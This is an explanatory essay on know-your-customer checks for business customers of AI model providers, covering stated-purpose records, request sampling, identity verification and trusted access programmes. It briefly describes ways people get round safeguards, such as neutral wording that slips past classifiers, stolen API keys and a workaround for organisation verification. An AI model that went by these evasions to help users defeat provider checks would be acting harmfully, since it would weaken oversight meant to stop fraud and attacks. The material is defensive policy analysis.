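# Know-your-customer checks on business users of general-purpose AI models

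## What are know-your-customer checks on AI business users, and where did the idea come from?

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are the steps a company takes to find out who a customer is and why they want its service, and then to monitor whether their conduct matches what it learned. Banks run them to keep out money launderers. Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, can run similar checks on the firms and developers that buy access to those models. The case for checking is that a general-purpose model can perform many unrelated tasks, from translating a contract to writing software, so a hospital and a fraud ring can buy the same product and the seller cannot tell them apart from the sale alone.

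### How a model reaches the public

The provider is the company that develops the model and sells access to it, usually without giving customers a copy. A customer's software sends a request over the internet to the provider's application programming interface (API). The provider's systems check the account's credentials, run the model on the request and return an answer. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues described this arrangement in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020), two years before ChatGPT. They found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all charged for their image-recognition services by usage, so each already kept some record of every customer's traffic.

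A business customer is a firm or developer that builds its own product or process on the provider's model, such as a tutoring app or a tool that sorts invoices. Writing on AI standards, such as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), often calls the developer of the model the "upstream" provider and the firm that sells a product containing it the "downstream" provider. The people who use the finished product are the end users. They deal with the business customer, and the upstream provider usually does not know who they are.

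A cloud platform, gateway or reseller often stands between the provider and the business customer. Google, for example, sells Anthropic's Claude models through its Vertex AI platform. It also monitors requests there for breaches of the rules, using automated and human review. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of governance mechanisms at four vendors, lists several Claude models among those that Google monitors. Resellers and relay services can be much more opaque. *KBF* (2026) presents a method for checking from outside which model is answering. In an audit of 28 unofficial endpoints, seven returned answers statistically inconsistent with the model they were supposed to offer. A developer can hardly be sure who is using its models through services this opaque.

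### Why single requests are not enough

Suppose a firm opens an account and tells the AI provider that it runs a customer-service bot for online shops. It then asks the model for a short, friendly text message telling a shopper that a parcel is waiting and that she can release it by paying a small redelivery fee at a link. A shop might well send that message, but so might a gang that steals card details. If the provider has only this request to go on, it has weak grounds for refusing.

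The provider can compare a month of the firm's requests with the firm's description of its business. A customer-service bot answers people who have written in, mostly about the same few shops and their return policies. If the firm's requests contain no incoming questions, and the outgoing messages carry the names of forty courier companies, the traffic does not match the description. This is a purpose mismatch, and the provider could find one even if no single message broke a rule.

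The parcel gang is invented, but Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic described the same difficulty in a 2025 paper, *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, about a version of the Claude model that could operate a computer. A user who asks it to click a button on a website may be testing the site's interface or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a program that scores each interaction for harm, so its score for one click doesn't reflect the thousands of others a click farm would make.

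People can also word requests for help with surveillance neutrally, as infrastructure design or data analysis, and classifiers trained on openly harmful language may then miss them, according to the case study *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026).

Even critics of KYC accept that a prompt alone may not show whether a user is honest. *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, a case against broad KYC mandates from the Cato Institute, a US libertarian think tank, describes a security tester for a rural hospital system and a member of a ransomware crew who give a model the same prompt, asking it to map a network's exposed services. Only information about the two users could separate them. The Cato Institute draws the opposite conclusion from the provider's. It argues that honest firms will describe themselves truthfully and criminals will pretend to be honest firms, so the scheme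 will end up filtering for candour. That seems right if the provider relies only on what users declare. If it also compares their traffic with the declaration, someone who lies on the form must make months of traffic fit the lie, which is harder. How much harder depends on how different the cover story is from the crime. The parcel gang would have to invent thousands of customer complaints, while a ransomware crew that claims to be a security firm would have to fake very little.

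### Purpose, identity and sampling

The check has three parts. The customer tells the provider what it will use the model for, which is called its stated purpose. The provider verifies who the customer is and assigns it a customer identifier, a unique code that links every request to that customer. From then on, the provider examines a chosen fraction of the requests, which is called request sampling, and compares them with the stated purpose.

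The parts of these checks depend on one another. If nobody reads the traffic, the provider cannot tell whether customers are keeping to their stated purpose. If nobody has asked for a purpose, a reviewer can compare sampled requests only with the provider's general rules, which is ordinary abuse monitoring and would let the parcel messages through. If the provider has not verified identity, a banned customer can return with a new email address and a new stated purpose, or spread a suspicious pattern over twenty accounts so that none of them looks odd. These checks do not cover end users directly, but a business customer can attach an end-user identifier to each request. This is a stable code, usually hashed so that the provider cannot read a name from it, that shows which requests come from the same person.

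Banks have long used the same structure. CFATF's *Recommendation 10*, the Caribbean edition of the standard that the Financial Action Task Force sets for banks worldwide, lists four measures of "customer due diligence". A bank must verify the customer's identity from independent documents; identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer; understand the purpose and intended nature of the relationship; and scrutinise transactions throughout to check that they are consistent with what it knows of the customer and its business. For a model provider, the verified customer identifier corresponds to the two identity measures, the stated purpose to the bank's question about purpose, and request sampling to the scrutiny of transactions. The last pair is the least alike. A bank transfer has an amount, a date and a counterparty, while a request to a model is free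 text that often contains other people's personal details, so a reviewer needs more judgement to decide whether it is consistent and sees more personal information. The standard also lets banks skip the question about purpose for low-risk customers and infer the answer from the kind of transactions they make. A model provider could do the same, but it would then have no independent statement of purpose to compare with the customer's requests.

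### Origins of the proposal

Monitoring was the first of these ideas to appear in print. Javadi and colleagues at Cambridge noted that the same object-recognition service can count warehouse stock for one customer and support video surveillance for another. They expected providers to care about this mainly because an objectionable application labelled "Powered by" their company could hurt their reputations, and also because they have terms of service to enforce. They mentioned that providers could vet applications in advance or require customers to specify their uses, but set those options aside because providers sell cloud services automatically, in a few clicks, and they wanted a method that suited this.

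So they proposed that providers look for warning signs in usage records, either signs particular to a risky service such as facial recognition or departures from a customer's normal pattern. They said these signs indicate only possible misuse. They also recognized that providers might be reluctant to look, because customers could resent the scrutiny and a provider may become liable for what it finds. Their scheme does not ask customers to declare what they will use the service for. Without a stated purpose, a provider can compare a customer only with its own past or with other customers, and comparison with its past will not reveal a firm that has misused the service at a steady rate from its first day.

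Asking customers to declare their intended use came in with structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, used this term for an arrangement in which a developer lets people use an AI system through an interface it controls, instead of giving them the software. The developer sets use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and adds controls on modification and reproduction to stop people from removing the use controls. Some use controls are built into the model and others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis can vet applicants and turn away those who want it for diagnosis, instead of removing medicine from the training data.

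Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI began selling through an API in 2020. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and disallowed others, such as spam. It judged the rest, including writing social media posts, case by case according to how sensitive the field was. Outside developers needed approval for their applications. OpenAI was wary of open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that a chatbot confined to mathematics questions would probably be acceptable. The developer could confine it by placing each user's question inside a fixed template that showed the model declining off-topic questions.

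Shevlane added that the provider can see the prompts that arrive through the API, so in theory it could notice if developers were making the chatbot "more open-ended than was previously promised". The later proposal rests on the same idea, that a provider can check a known customer's requests against what that customer promised. Shevlane reported no case in which anyone had caught a developer this way. The line against open-ended chatbots did not last, as OpenAI released one of its own, ChatGPT, in November 2022. A provider's view of which purposes are acceptable can change quickly, and a scheme based on stated purposes has to allow for that.

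He also addressed the objection that this approach concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in whom they admit. He answered first that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access, much as the state, rather than the shopkeeper, sets the drinking age. His second answer was that open release spreads power less evenly than it seems to, because it lets everyone use the technology without giving them a say over how others use it. People who already have money or legal authority may gain most. An employee, for example, cannot use a workplace surveillance system to monitor the boss. The first answer is stronger, but somebody would have to write those rules, and until then the provider decides who gets access.

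By 2024, the separate parts of these checks were appearing regularly in the literature. Gipiškis and colleagues (2024) listed limits on a deployer's scope, access through a monitored central point, and KYC policies in their catalogue of risk measures for use in technical standards. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) combined the parts more fully in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. A laboratory could ask applicants for a statement of intended use, as universities ask scientists who do potentially dangerous research to submit their protocols for review. It could check identity as banks do, with government documents and lists of known terrorists. It would also need a way to "verify that a user's queries over time align with their stated intention". For this they borrowed signals from finance, such as heavier use than the customer had led the provider to expect,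 or a change in who owns the account.

Shah and colleagues had a narrower aim than stopping groups like the parcel gang. They proposed these reviews for access to models with dual-use capabilities, which can help both attackers and defenders, and they wanted to prevent harm large enough to significantly damage humanity. Extending the reviews to every business customer goes further and adds burdens that they did not have to justify.

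Providers now routinely use part of what these checks require. *Beyond Training* found that all four vendors it examined, including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Google, offer "authenticated account identity and request tracing, not full regulatory KYC". This lets a vendor link logged requests to an account. The study describes as an advantage that the vendor need not judge which deployments are worrying. Comparing a customer's requests with its stated purpose would add that judgement.

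### Computing power, refusals and filters

Much of the writing on KYC and AI concerns a different market, the renting of computing power. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify customers who rent enough chips to train the most advanced models, keep records on them and report high-risk ones. The requirement would apply above a threshold of total computing operations, which cloud companies can calculate from the chip-hours they already bill, without looking at what the customer is computing. Egan and Heim wanted to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese firms from buying certain chips but not from renting them. Their proposal expressly excluded computing power for running finished models.

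In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes an international version in which large customers would also document their intended AI projects.

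The two kinds of check are easy to confuse because the AI developer appears in both. It is checked as a customer when it rents chips, and it checks its own customers when it sells access to a finished model. Both checks look for a mismatch between a customer's stated purpose and its actual use. BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, discusses them together and lists as a warning sign for cloud companies a developer that uses far more computing power than its declared project needs. A model provider has much more information to check because it handles the text of the requests. That access makes the method promising, but it also causes most of the unease about privacy.

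Refusals and content filters work on the same traffic as KYC checks, but they apply to a text largely regardless of who sent it. Developers train models to decline harmful requests and run classifiers over requests and answers to block what the training misses. Because a filter has the same setting for a hospital's security tester and a ransomware crew, it will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Shah and colleagues accordingly treat refusal training, monitoring and access restrictions as separate layers, though they count a user's past interactions and background among the possible inputs to monitoring. The layers can also inform one another, since repeated filter hits are a reason to look again at a customer's declaration.

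### Misuse, and accidents as a lesser aim

The checks are aimed at misuse, which Shah and colleagues define as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. A business account can be misused in several ways. The customer may be a front from the start, like the parcel gang. An honest firm may later add a product that it never mentioned and that the provider would have refused. Or the customer may be a victim, because someone has stolen its credentials or its end users have found a way to make its customer-service bot do something else. A mismatch would look much the same to the provider in all these cases, although the provider should close the account of a front and telephone a customer that is a victim.

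Accidental harm is a less important reason for these checks. Shevlane intended structured access to prevent harm whether or not the user meant it, and his example of medical diagnosis is mostly about well-meaning people relying on a tool that is not good enough. Gipiškis and colleagues likewise favour limits on scope so that firms do not use models in settings where nobody has tested them. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, leave mistakes to ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, because mistakes involve no adversary. With an honest customer, the provider can mostly rely on the declaration anyway. If a firm says it wants to give dosage advice, the provider can refuse, or require a pharmacist to review the answers, before the firm sends any requests.

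## How does a provider find out what a customer intends to do with the model?

Most business customers never tell a provider what they want its model for. They accept a usage policy, add a payment card and start sending requests. Providers ask for more mainly when a customer wants something out of the ordinary, such as an exception to the policy or a model that will help attack a network in order to test it. Each extra question costs both sides time, so it is worth asking only if the provider can later check the answer against something, or hold the customer to it. (A stated purpose is also different from an "intended purpose", the EU AI Act's term for the use that a system's own provider has in mind.)

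### Accepting a policy or picking a category

A usage policy is mostly a list of things the customer promises not to do. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits fraud, spam, real-money gambling and political campaigning, among many other things. A customer who accepts the policy tells OpenAI only that it does not plan any prohibited use. OpenAI can then check the customer's requests against the same rules it applies to everybody.

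Some usage rules depend on facts that don't appear in any request to the model. OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in areas such as housing, credit and employment without human review. If a letting agency sends the model a tenant's application and gets back a recommendation, OpenAI handles the same text whether a manager reads the recommendation or software acts on it. To apply the rule, OpenAI would have to ask how the agency uses the recommendations, and its policy has no routine step for asking. OpenAI requires prior approval for services that let third parties use its models directly, but it exempts firms that only build the models into features of their own products.

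A provider can ask customers to pick a category of use from a menu, which takes a few seconds and gives the provider a stated use to compare with what the account actually does. If an account listed under "customer support" sends mostly source code, a program can flag the mismatch without understanding much about the business. However, the category cannot distinguish between uses that look alike. An honest shop and a gang running parcel scams would both choose "customer support", and their messages would share most of their vocabulary.

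### What OpenAI asked of GPT-3 developers

OpenAI once required every developer to state a product's purpose in writing and go through a "production review" before launching it. It introduced the review when it opened its API in 2020. Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the use case, how open-ended and risky the application was, who its end users were and what the developer would do about misuse. They gave particular weight to open-endedness, because an application that lets anyone produce large amounts of text from any prompt is easy to abuse. Developers could make a product more acceptable by limiting its topics, capping the length of inputs and answers, or keeping a person in the loop.

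On its review form, OpenAI asked developers for a summary of at most five lines and the single use case that fitted best. It also asked how much usage they expected, how many characters an end user could type, how long an answer could be, who the users were and what safeguards the product had. Developers had to attach a video of up to two minutes for each feature, showing several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. OpenAI aimed to reply within two business days.

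The video was useful because it let a reviewer see what the product did when a user strayed from the intended use, which a developer can easily leave out of a description. The numbers could be checked automatically. If a developer declared inputs of 200 characters and its software began sending 5,000, a program could detect the mismatch. The rest of the form mainly helped a reviewer decide whether to approve the application.

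Reviewers sorted the answers using the allowed, barred and case-by-case uses that Shevlane described, which OpenAI kept revising. According to its policy changelog, OpenAI clarified in February 2021 that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed, and in March it added detailed requirements for the case-by-case uses. It then phased out the process in stages. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could sign up and experiment immediately, though they still needed a review before launching (OpenAI 2021). From October 2022 they could launch as soon as they had submitted a form. By then OpenAI asked for a description of about two sentences, one short recording, and confirmation that the product sent end-user identifiers. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications.

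OpenAI said it stopped requiring developers to register their applications because a mix of automated and manual monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers". A developer quoted this notice in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. OpenAI later said in *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* that better automated monitoring had made the change possible.

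OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had written its use-case guidelines with disinformation and malware in mind, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. In a pilot, its limits on output length, meant to hinder long propaganda articles, had little effect on violations. A customer's answer about output length, one of the easiest on the form to check, was therefore of little use in judging whether the customer was dangerous.

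Those hundreds of cases are weak evidence that the review had failed. It covered applications about to go live, so someone who wanted spam for his own use could generate it from an experimental account without filling in a form. The cases do suggest that a provider who asks about purpose only at launch will miss people who have no product to launch.

Ending the review also had a drawback, because developers with borderline products could no longer get a ruling in advance. The developer who quoted the notice asked whether products that make users supply their own API keys were now acceptable, and other developers answered with guesses.

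### Applying for capabilities that others cannot get

Providers now ask for a detailed purpose mostly in trusted access programmes, which give vetted customers capabilities withheld from others. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tries to identify the biology requests for which it matters who is asking. Its benchmark has 542 prompts, all written by specialists. The paper recommends that models refuse to answer 249 of them, on subjects such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, for anyone except perhaps biosecurity specialists who have passed in-depth vetting. It recommends that models always answer another 144, which cover harmless biology and general questions about risky topics. The remaining 149 concern dual-use research, such as general methods for engineering viruses, and a model could refuse to answer them for the public but answer them for verified researchers. A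 scientist's stated purpose would matter mainly for those 149. These proportions describe the benchmark, and Marshall and colleagues stress that dangerous material is a tiny fraction of biology, so a provider that demanded a research plan from every biology customer would be asking nearly all of them unnecessarily.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers less restricted models to select institutions that already have a service agreement. Institutions ask their account representative for an application, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls along with the intended use. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but requests associated with weaponisation stay blocked. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, directs customers to the program if ordinary safeguards interfere with legitimate life-science work.

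The application form in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to have a research purpose "consistent with the applicant's institutional mission". This last condition lets OpenAI check the purpose against something other than the applicant's own word. For example, a request to study poultry viruses would fit the website, staff and history of a veterinary vaccine maker, but not those of a marketing agency. However, the check only tests whether the purpose is plausible on the day of the application, and a dishonest employee of the vaccine maker would pass.

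OpenAI addresses the risk of misuse by a customer's own employees with questions about the organisation. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insiders, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees access to the programme. The customer also agrees to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. For GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, OpenAI's *Request access* adds criteria of public benefit and secure systems, and limits access to individuals with "a defined, approved need". A named person is more useful than a written statement of purpose if requests start to look odd, because the provider can call someone who knows what the laboratory is working on.

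OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, introduced as Trusted Access for Cyber and now called Daybreak, has two levels. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malware and sorting reported vulnerabilities. Daybreak Red adds specialised models for approved organisations that do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) or develop exploits. Reviewers may ask about the organisation, its security skills, the workflows it wants to support and the account it will use. They weigh identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

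That last factor has little to do with honesty. By that measure, a team that maintains software used by thousands of companies should rank above an equally honest firm that protects only itself. This makes sense if the aim is to give defenders a head start on attackers, since a company with that aim would first decide whom the capability should help and then match the vetting to the capability's danger. A refusal from Daybreak therefore does not imply that the applicant lied.

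Approval after the review is narrow. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* limits a Blue approval to a particular person or service, project, model and product. In OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company moves from intake and eligibility review through setup to a "bounded first workflow". On one recent model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the customer's software must also name the programme in each request, or the ordinary refusals apply. The customer therefore declares that each request with reduced refusals on that model belongs to the approved security work. OpenAI could compare just those requests with the approved purpose, without checking the company's translation and bookkeeping.

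Approved firms may use Daybreak only internally, which excludes the business customers who are hardest to check, those who build products for other people. To be considered for a later phase, a company that wants to sell a security product built on Daybreak has to register through OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner*, where it describes the customer need, the proposed use and what it hopes to build.

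**Security at Anthropic.** Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* had a single level of access until October 2026 and now has three, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Anthropic does not offer Specialized Access to people who reach Claude through another company's application. As with Daybreak, approved customers may use the models internally, for instance on their own code, and the ordinary usage policy still applies. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* is a form for customers whose work the safeguards have blocked and who believe that work is legitimate. This is an efficient way to choose whom to question, because customers whose work never triggers the safeguards do not have to fill it in. In April 2026 the form still excluded organisations on zero data retention, the arrangement under which the provider stores no requests. An earlier version of the programme's instructions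 gave a target of two business days for a decision, the same target OpenAI set for GPT-3 applications. That is enough time for reviewers to look up a company but hardly enough to investigate it.

In the strictest arrangements, the customer signs terms that permit a single purpose. Under its usage policies, OpenAI may grant a partner an exception to a prohibition after reviewing the partner, the use, the safeguards and the compliance commitments. The exception applies only to that partner, use and set of conditions. For government security work, OpenAI limits access to an approved government mission, environment or piece of infrastructure and rules out general corporate security, product development and resale. A provider can sometimes build the limit into the product instead, which leaves the customer little room to use it for anything else. Shevlane gives the example of Google's Vision API,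 whose facial recognition worked only on a particular set of celebrities and was open only to selected customers.

### A purpose record for a furniture shop

Most business customers don't need these programmes. For example, a furniture shop with a Dutch and a Belgian website might want a chatbot for customer support. It could reasonably describe its purpose as "customer support for a furniture shop", but the provider can test only part of that answer. The shop could expand it into the following record in perhaps 15 minutes, mostly from figures it already has.

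| Item | What the shop declares | Traffic that would contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topics | Orders, deliveries, returns, assembly and care of its furniture; the bot declines anything else | A steady share of full answers on other subjects |
| Users | Shoppers who open the chat on its websites | Conversations with no question from a shopper; messages written for people who have not been in touch |
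| Languages | Dutch and French, some English | Regular traffic in Polish or Portuguese |
| Volume | About 400 conversations a day with six answers each, up to three times that in the January sale | More than 7,200 requests a day, or an even flow through the night |
| Tools | Look up an order; book a return | A tool that sends text messages or browses the web |
| Excluded uses | Marketing messages, credit decisions, screening of job applicants | Any regular use of these kinds |

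The provider can check the volume line with arithmetic. Four hundred conversations with six answers each make 2,400 requests a day, and the sale triples that to 7,200. If the account sends 30,000 on a Tuesday in May, either the shop has changed or someone else is using its credentials. The tools line is the easiest to check, because the customer's software normally describes any tools the chatbot can call to the model along with the request. The provider can therefore see that the bot is able to send text messages before it has sent one.

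A provider checking use against the topics line should allow for some off-topic requests. Shoppers will ask a furniture bot for poems, homework answers and opinions on the election, and the shop can't control that. The bot's responses matter more, which is why the record states that it declines such requests. A few lapses show that the prompt is badly written. If half the answers are school essays, either students are using the bot as a free chatbot or the shop has begun selling access to it.

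The parcel gang could fill in the same record, but its messages go to strangers, so its activity would contradict the users line on the first day, and probably the tools line too.

Suppose the shop's marketing agency fills in the form: "AI-powered customer engagement for the home and lifestyle sector, across multiple markets, with volumes depending on demand." Nothing the account could plausibly send would contradict this description. A fake redelivery notice would count as customer engagement, any language could belong to one of the markets, and no volume is too high. The agency may not be hiding anything, because people also write this way to avoid having to ask again.

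Reviewers who only need to approve or reject a product encourage general descriptions of its intended use. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, a developer asked how specific a GPT-3 application had to be. The reply was that a high-level summary should be fine, because the review was meant to make sure the product was safe and the reviewers could always follow up. That was sensible for a launch decision, but it would have left little to compare with the product's traffic a year later.

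Some current contracts also define approved uses too broadly to show what a customer intends to do. OpenAI's biology terms list uses ranging from vaccine development to quality assurance and "life-sciences diligence", which together cover most of the industry's work. The only specific limit in the clause restricts the customer to activities "described in Customer's approved application", so how much it limits the customer depends on how carefully someone wrote the application.

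In cybersecurity, a provider can't easily tell whether a network scan is authorised, because the requests look the same whether or not the network's owner agreed to it. A provider could ask for the domains and address ranges that the customer owns or has permission to test, and treat a scan of anything else as contradicting what the customer said. OpenAI leaves this mostly to the customer, whom it advises to check each proposed action against the approved scope before the software carries it out. That choice is defensible for a consultancy whose clients change every week, because a list kept by the provider would be out of date most of the time.

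Some honest customers cannot describe their purpose precisely. A company that gives a general assistant to all 5,000 of its staff cannot list the topics, because they depend on each person's work. The provider can still hold the company to stated limits on who uses the model, how much they use it, which tools it connects to and what it may not be used for. But the check is weaker for such a customer, and a dishonest applicant may well notice that a general description leaves the most room for misuse.

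### False statements and outdated ones

The main objection to these checks is that a customer can lie on a form in a few minutes and honest firms often change what they do, so the provider ends up with false information about its worst customers and outdated information about its best. OpenAI partly concedes the point about lying in *Request Daybreak Access*, where it says that it does not expect the extra information it collects to prevent all misuse and relies on it only in combination with other safeguards.

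A provider can treat lying about intended use as a reason to remove a customer. Under the terms of its cyber and biology programmes, OpenAI treats false or misleading information on the form as a material breach and may suspend access without a refund. If it discovers that a supposed security firm has no clients and no staff, it can close the account without first proving that anyone used the model for a break-in. The cyber terms also make the customer cover the costs, with no cap on its liability, if misuse of its credentials leads to claims against OpenAI. That worries a company with assets, but a shell company can ignore it unless the provider has verified who is behind it.

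The other reply is that a detailed record commits the liar to what he declares. This makes lying harder even for the ransomware crew in the Cato Institute's example, whose cover story closely resembles the crime, because the liar has to choose numbers, tools and exclusions as well as a story. If he declares a small business to avoid attention, the provider can set the account's quota to match, which limits his fraud even if the provider never discovers the lie. If he declares a large and varied business, he invites more questions at the start. A well-informed liar can still find a story that fits, and I expect professional criminals to learn which stories work, so the record mainly stops people who are careless or in a hurry.

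Change among honest customers is the more common problem, and probably the more expensive one. By spring the furniture shop may have started using the same account to write product descriptions, opened a German website, and begun summarising job applications in its personnel department. All three differ from what the provider has on record. The first two are harmless and not worth an hour of a reviewer's time. The third was an excluded use, and employment is one of the areas in which OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions, so the provider has good reason to discuss it with the customer.

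A provider can make updates easy by letting customers edit their own records, with most edits taking effect at once and a review only when an edit touches a sensitive area or removes an exclusion. OpenAI's procedure of October 2022 worked roughly like this. Developers described a new product in two sentences and launched it without waiting. OpenAI's present terms for trusted access are stricter. The customer must notify OpenAI in writing immediately if any information on the form is no longer accurate and complete, and failing to do so is itself a material breach. Under a literal reading, a hospital is in breach if its head of security leaves and nobody remembers to tell OpenAI. If many careful customers are in breach at any time, a breach is weak evidence that a particular customer is dishonest, and the provider has a pretext for removing almost anyone.

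Making it easy for customers to update their stated use also helps dishonest customers, who can edit the record to match their traffic once the provider starts asking questions. The provider can keep a dated copy of every version, then treat an edit made before the traffic changed as advance notice and check one made the day after a query. The order of changes may also be informative. A firm that won approval for customer support and switched to bulk text messages a week later deserves a telephone call, even if its record is now accurate.

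Much of the drift would disappear if each purpose had its own project, as in the security programmes. In the Claude Console, an approval already applies only to the workspaces the customer assigns it to, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. The shop's personnel department could open a separate project for job applications, with its own record, and the support bot would still be used as its record describes.

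## How are requests tied to a known customer and the people behind it?

The furniture shop's record is useful only if the provider can tell which requests come from the shop. Every request carries an API key, which belongs to an account. From the account, the provider may be able to trace a payment card, a registered company, a named person at that company and the shopper who typed the question. Each of these proves something different, and most customers need only a key, an account and a payment card to start sending requests.

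| Layer | What it proves | What it leaves open | How it links to other layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API key | The sender holds a secret that the provider issued to an account | Who is holding it now | The provider's records tie each key to one account, often to one project |
| Account | Somebody controls an email address and accepted the terms | Whether the name is real, and how many other accounts the same person has | Log-in records show devices and network addresses |
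| Payment method | A bank approved a charge | Whether the payer is the customer | The same card may pay for several accounts |
| Verified organisation | A business with this name and number is on an official register | Whether it does what it told the provider | Registration number, address, and the person who applied for it |
| Verified person | Someone with a genuine ID and a matching face was present on one day | Who has used the account since | The same ID may turn up at another account |
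| End user | The business customer gave this code to one of its users | Whether that user exists | Only the business customer's own user list |

### Keys, accounts and cards

The provider's systems check the API key and usually nothing else about the sender. A thief who copies the key from a badly protected file therefore gets both the customer's access and the trust the provider places in that customer. Vetting customers makes this worse, because an approved hospital's key is worth more to a thief than an unknown start-up's. OpenAI tells customers in its *Safety best practices* to revoke a key promptly if they think someone else has it, but that helps only customers who have noticed the theft.

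For its most dangerous models, OpenAI checks the network a request comes from as well as the key. Customers of GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities, must give OpenAI a list of network addresses before they send any requests. By default, OpenAI accepts requests only from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, so someone who stole a key would also have to get inside the customer's network. The furniture shop could probably do the same, since its chatbot runs on a server with a fixed address, but it would be inconvenient for a developer who works from home and on trains.

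An account by itself shows little more than a working email address. A payment card adds a check by the bank, which normally identifies a customer before issuing a card. The provider doesn't see the bank's file, and the card may be stolen or belong to an employer, but the provider gets a payment history. *Beyond Training* reports that OpenAI moves customers up through usage tiers as their payments pass $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000. A new account therefore cannot start with the largest limits. In 2025, customers also had to register a payment method before OpenAI would verify their organisation, according to *OpenAI API Organization Authentication*, a developer guide by ax Inc.

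### Verifying the organisation and the person

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking API customers to verify their organisations before they could use its newest models. Someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts*. OpenAI said it was responding to "a small minority of developers" who deliberately broke its usage policies.

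Despite its name, this check covered a person more than an organisation. In the forum thread *Organization Verification failed after identity verification*, a customer who had trouble with the check said he got around it by inviting someone who had never verified anything to join the account as an owner. That person's Canadian passport was enough to verify the organisation, although nothing about the organisation had changed. In another thread, *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a customer had verified his personal account first and then could not verify his business, which needed the new models more. He was told to try another ID or wait 90 days. An organisation that could find a second person could therefore easily get around the rule, which was a real obstacle for someone who worked alone.

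OpenAI has since separated the two checks. Under OpenAI's current *API Organization Verification* rules, a business check can require the organisation's legal name, address, tax or registration number, a description of its activities or intended use, and proof that the applicant may act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official registers and run a risk screening. The identity check requires a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. The 90-day period no longer applies. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who attempts more may lose access.

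The single-use rule is awkward for a freelancer managing eight clients' accounts, because the freelancer's ID can verify only one of them. When the 2025 version appeared, Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* described this restriction as one of the rule's likely aims, since tying each developer to a single client organisation makes the organisations easier to vet. It also seems reasonable for the other seven clients to put forward someone of their own, since they will be answerable for their accounts.

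OpenAI does not run these checks on every API customer, but it may require one or both before a customer can use certain products, features, models or programmes. Advertisers need only the business check. A customer that fails can keep its existing access, and OpenAI's staff cannot manually override the result. The parcel gang could therefore write its redelivery messages with an older model without showing a passport. OpenAI also occasionally asks individual users for ID to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and makes no exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*.

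In April 2026 Anthropic introduced ID checks that required a physical passport, driver's licence or national identity card and, in some cases, a live selfie, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* reported. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic has since added a business check, which asks for the organisation's legal name, address and registration number as well as the ID of the person acting for it. It still uses both checks only "for a few use cases", according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. Users may see the request when they try to use certain capabilities, or during routine integrity checks and other safety and compliance measures. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that Anthropic had not specified the use cases.

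A change to Anthropic's privacy policy in July 2026 caused more alarm than its scope justified. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reported a company spokesperson's statement that the change concerned a small subset of users whose accounts had been flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal. The ID check helps Anthropic decide about accounts it already suspects, but it has no effect on accounts that have attracted no attention. An API customer who never asks for a restricted capability and is never flagged will probably not be asked for ID.

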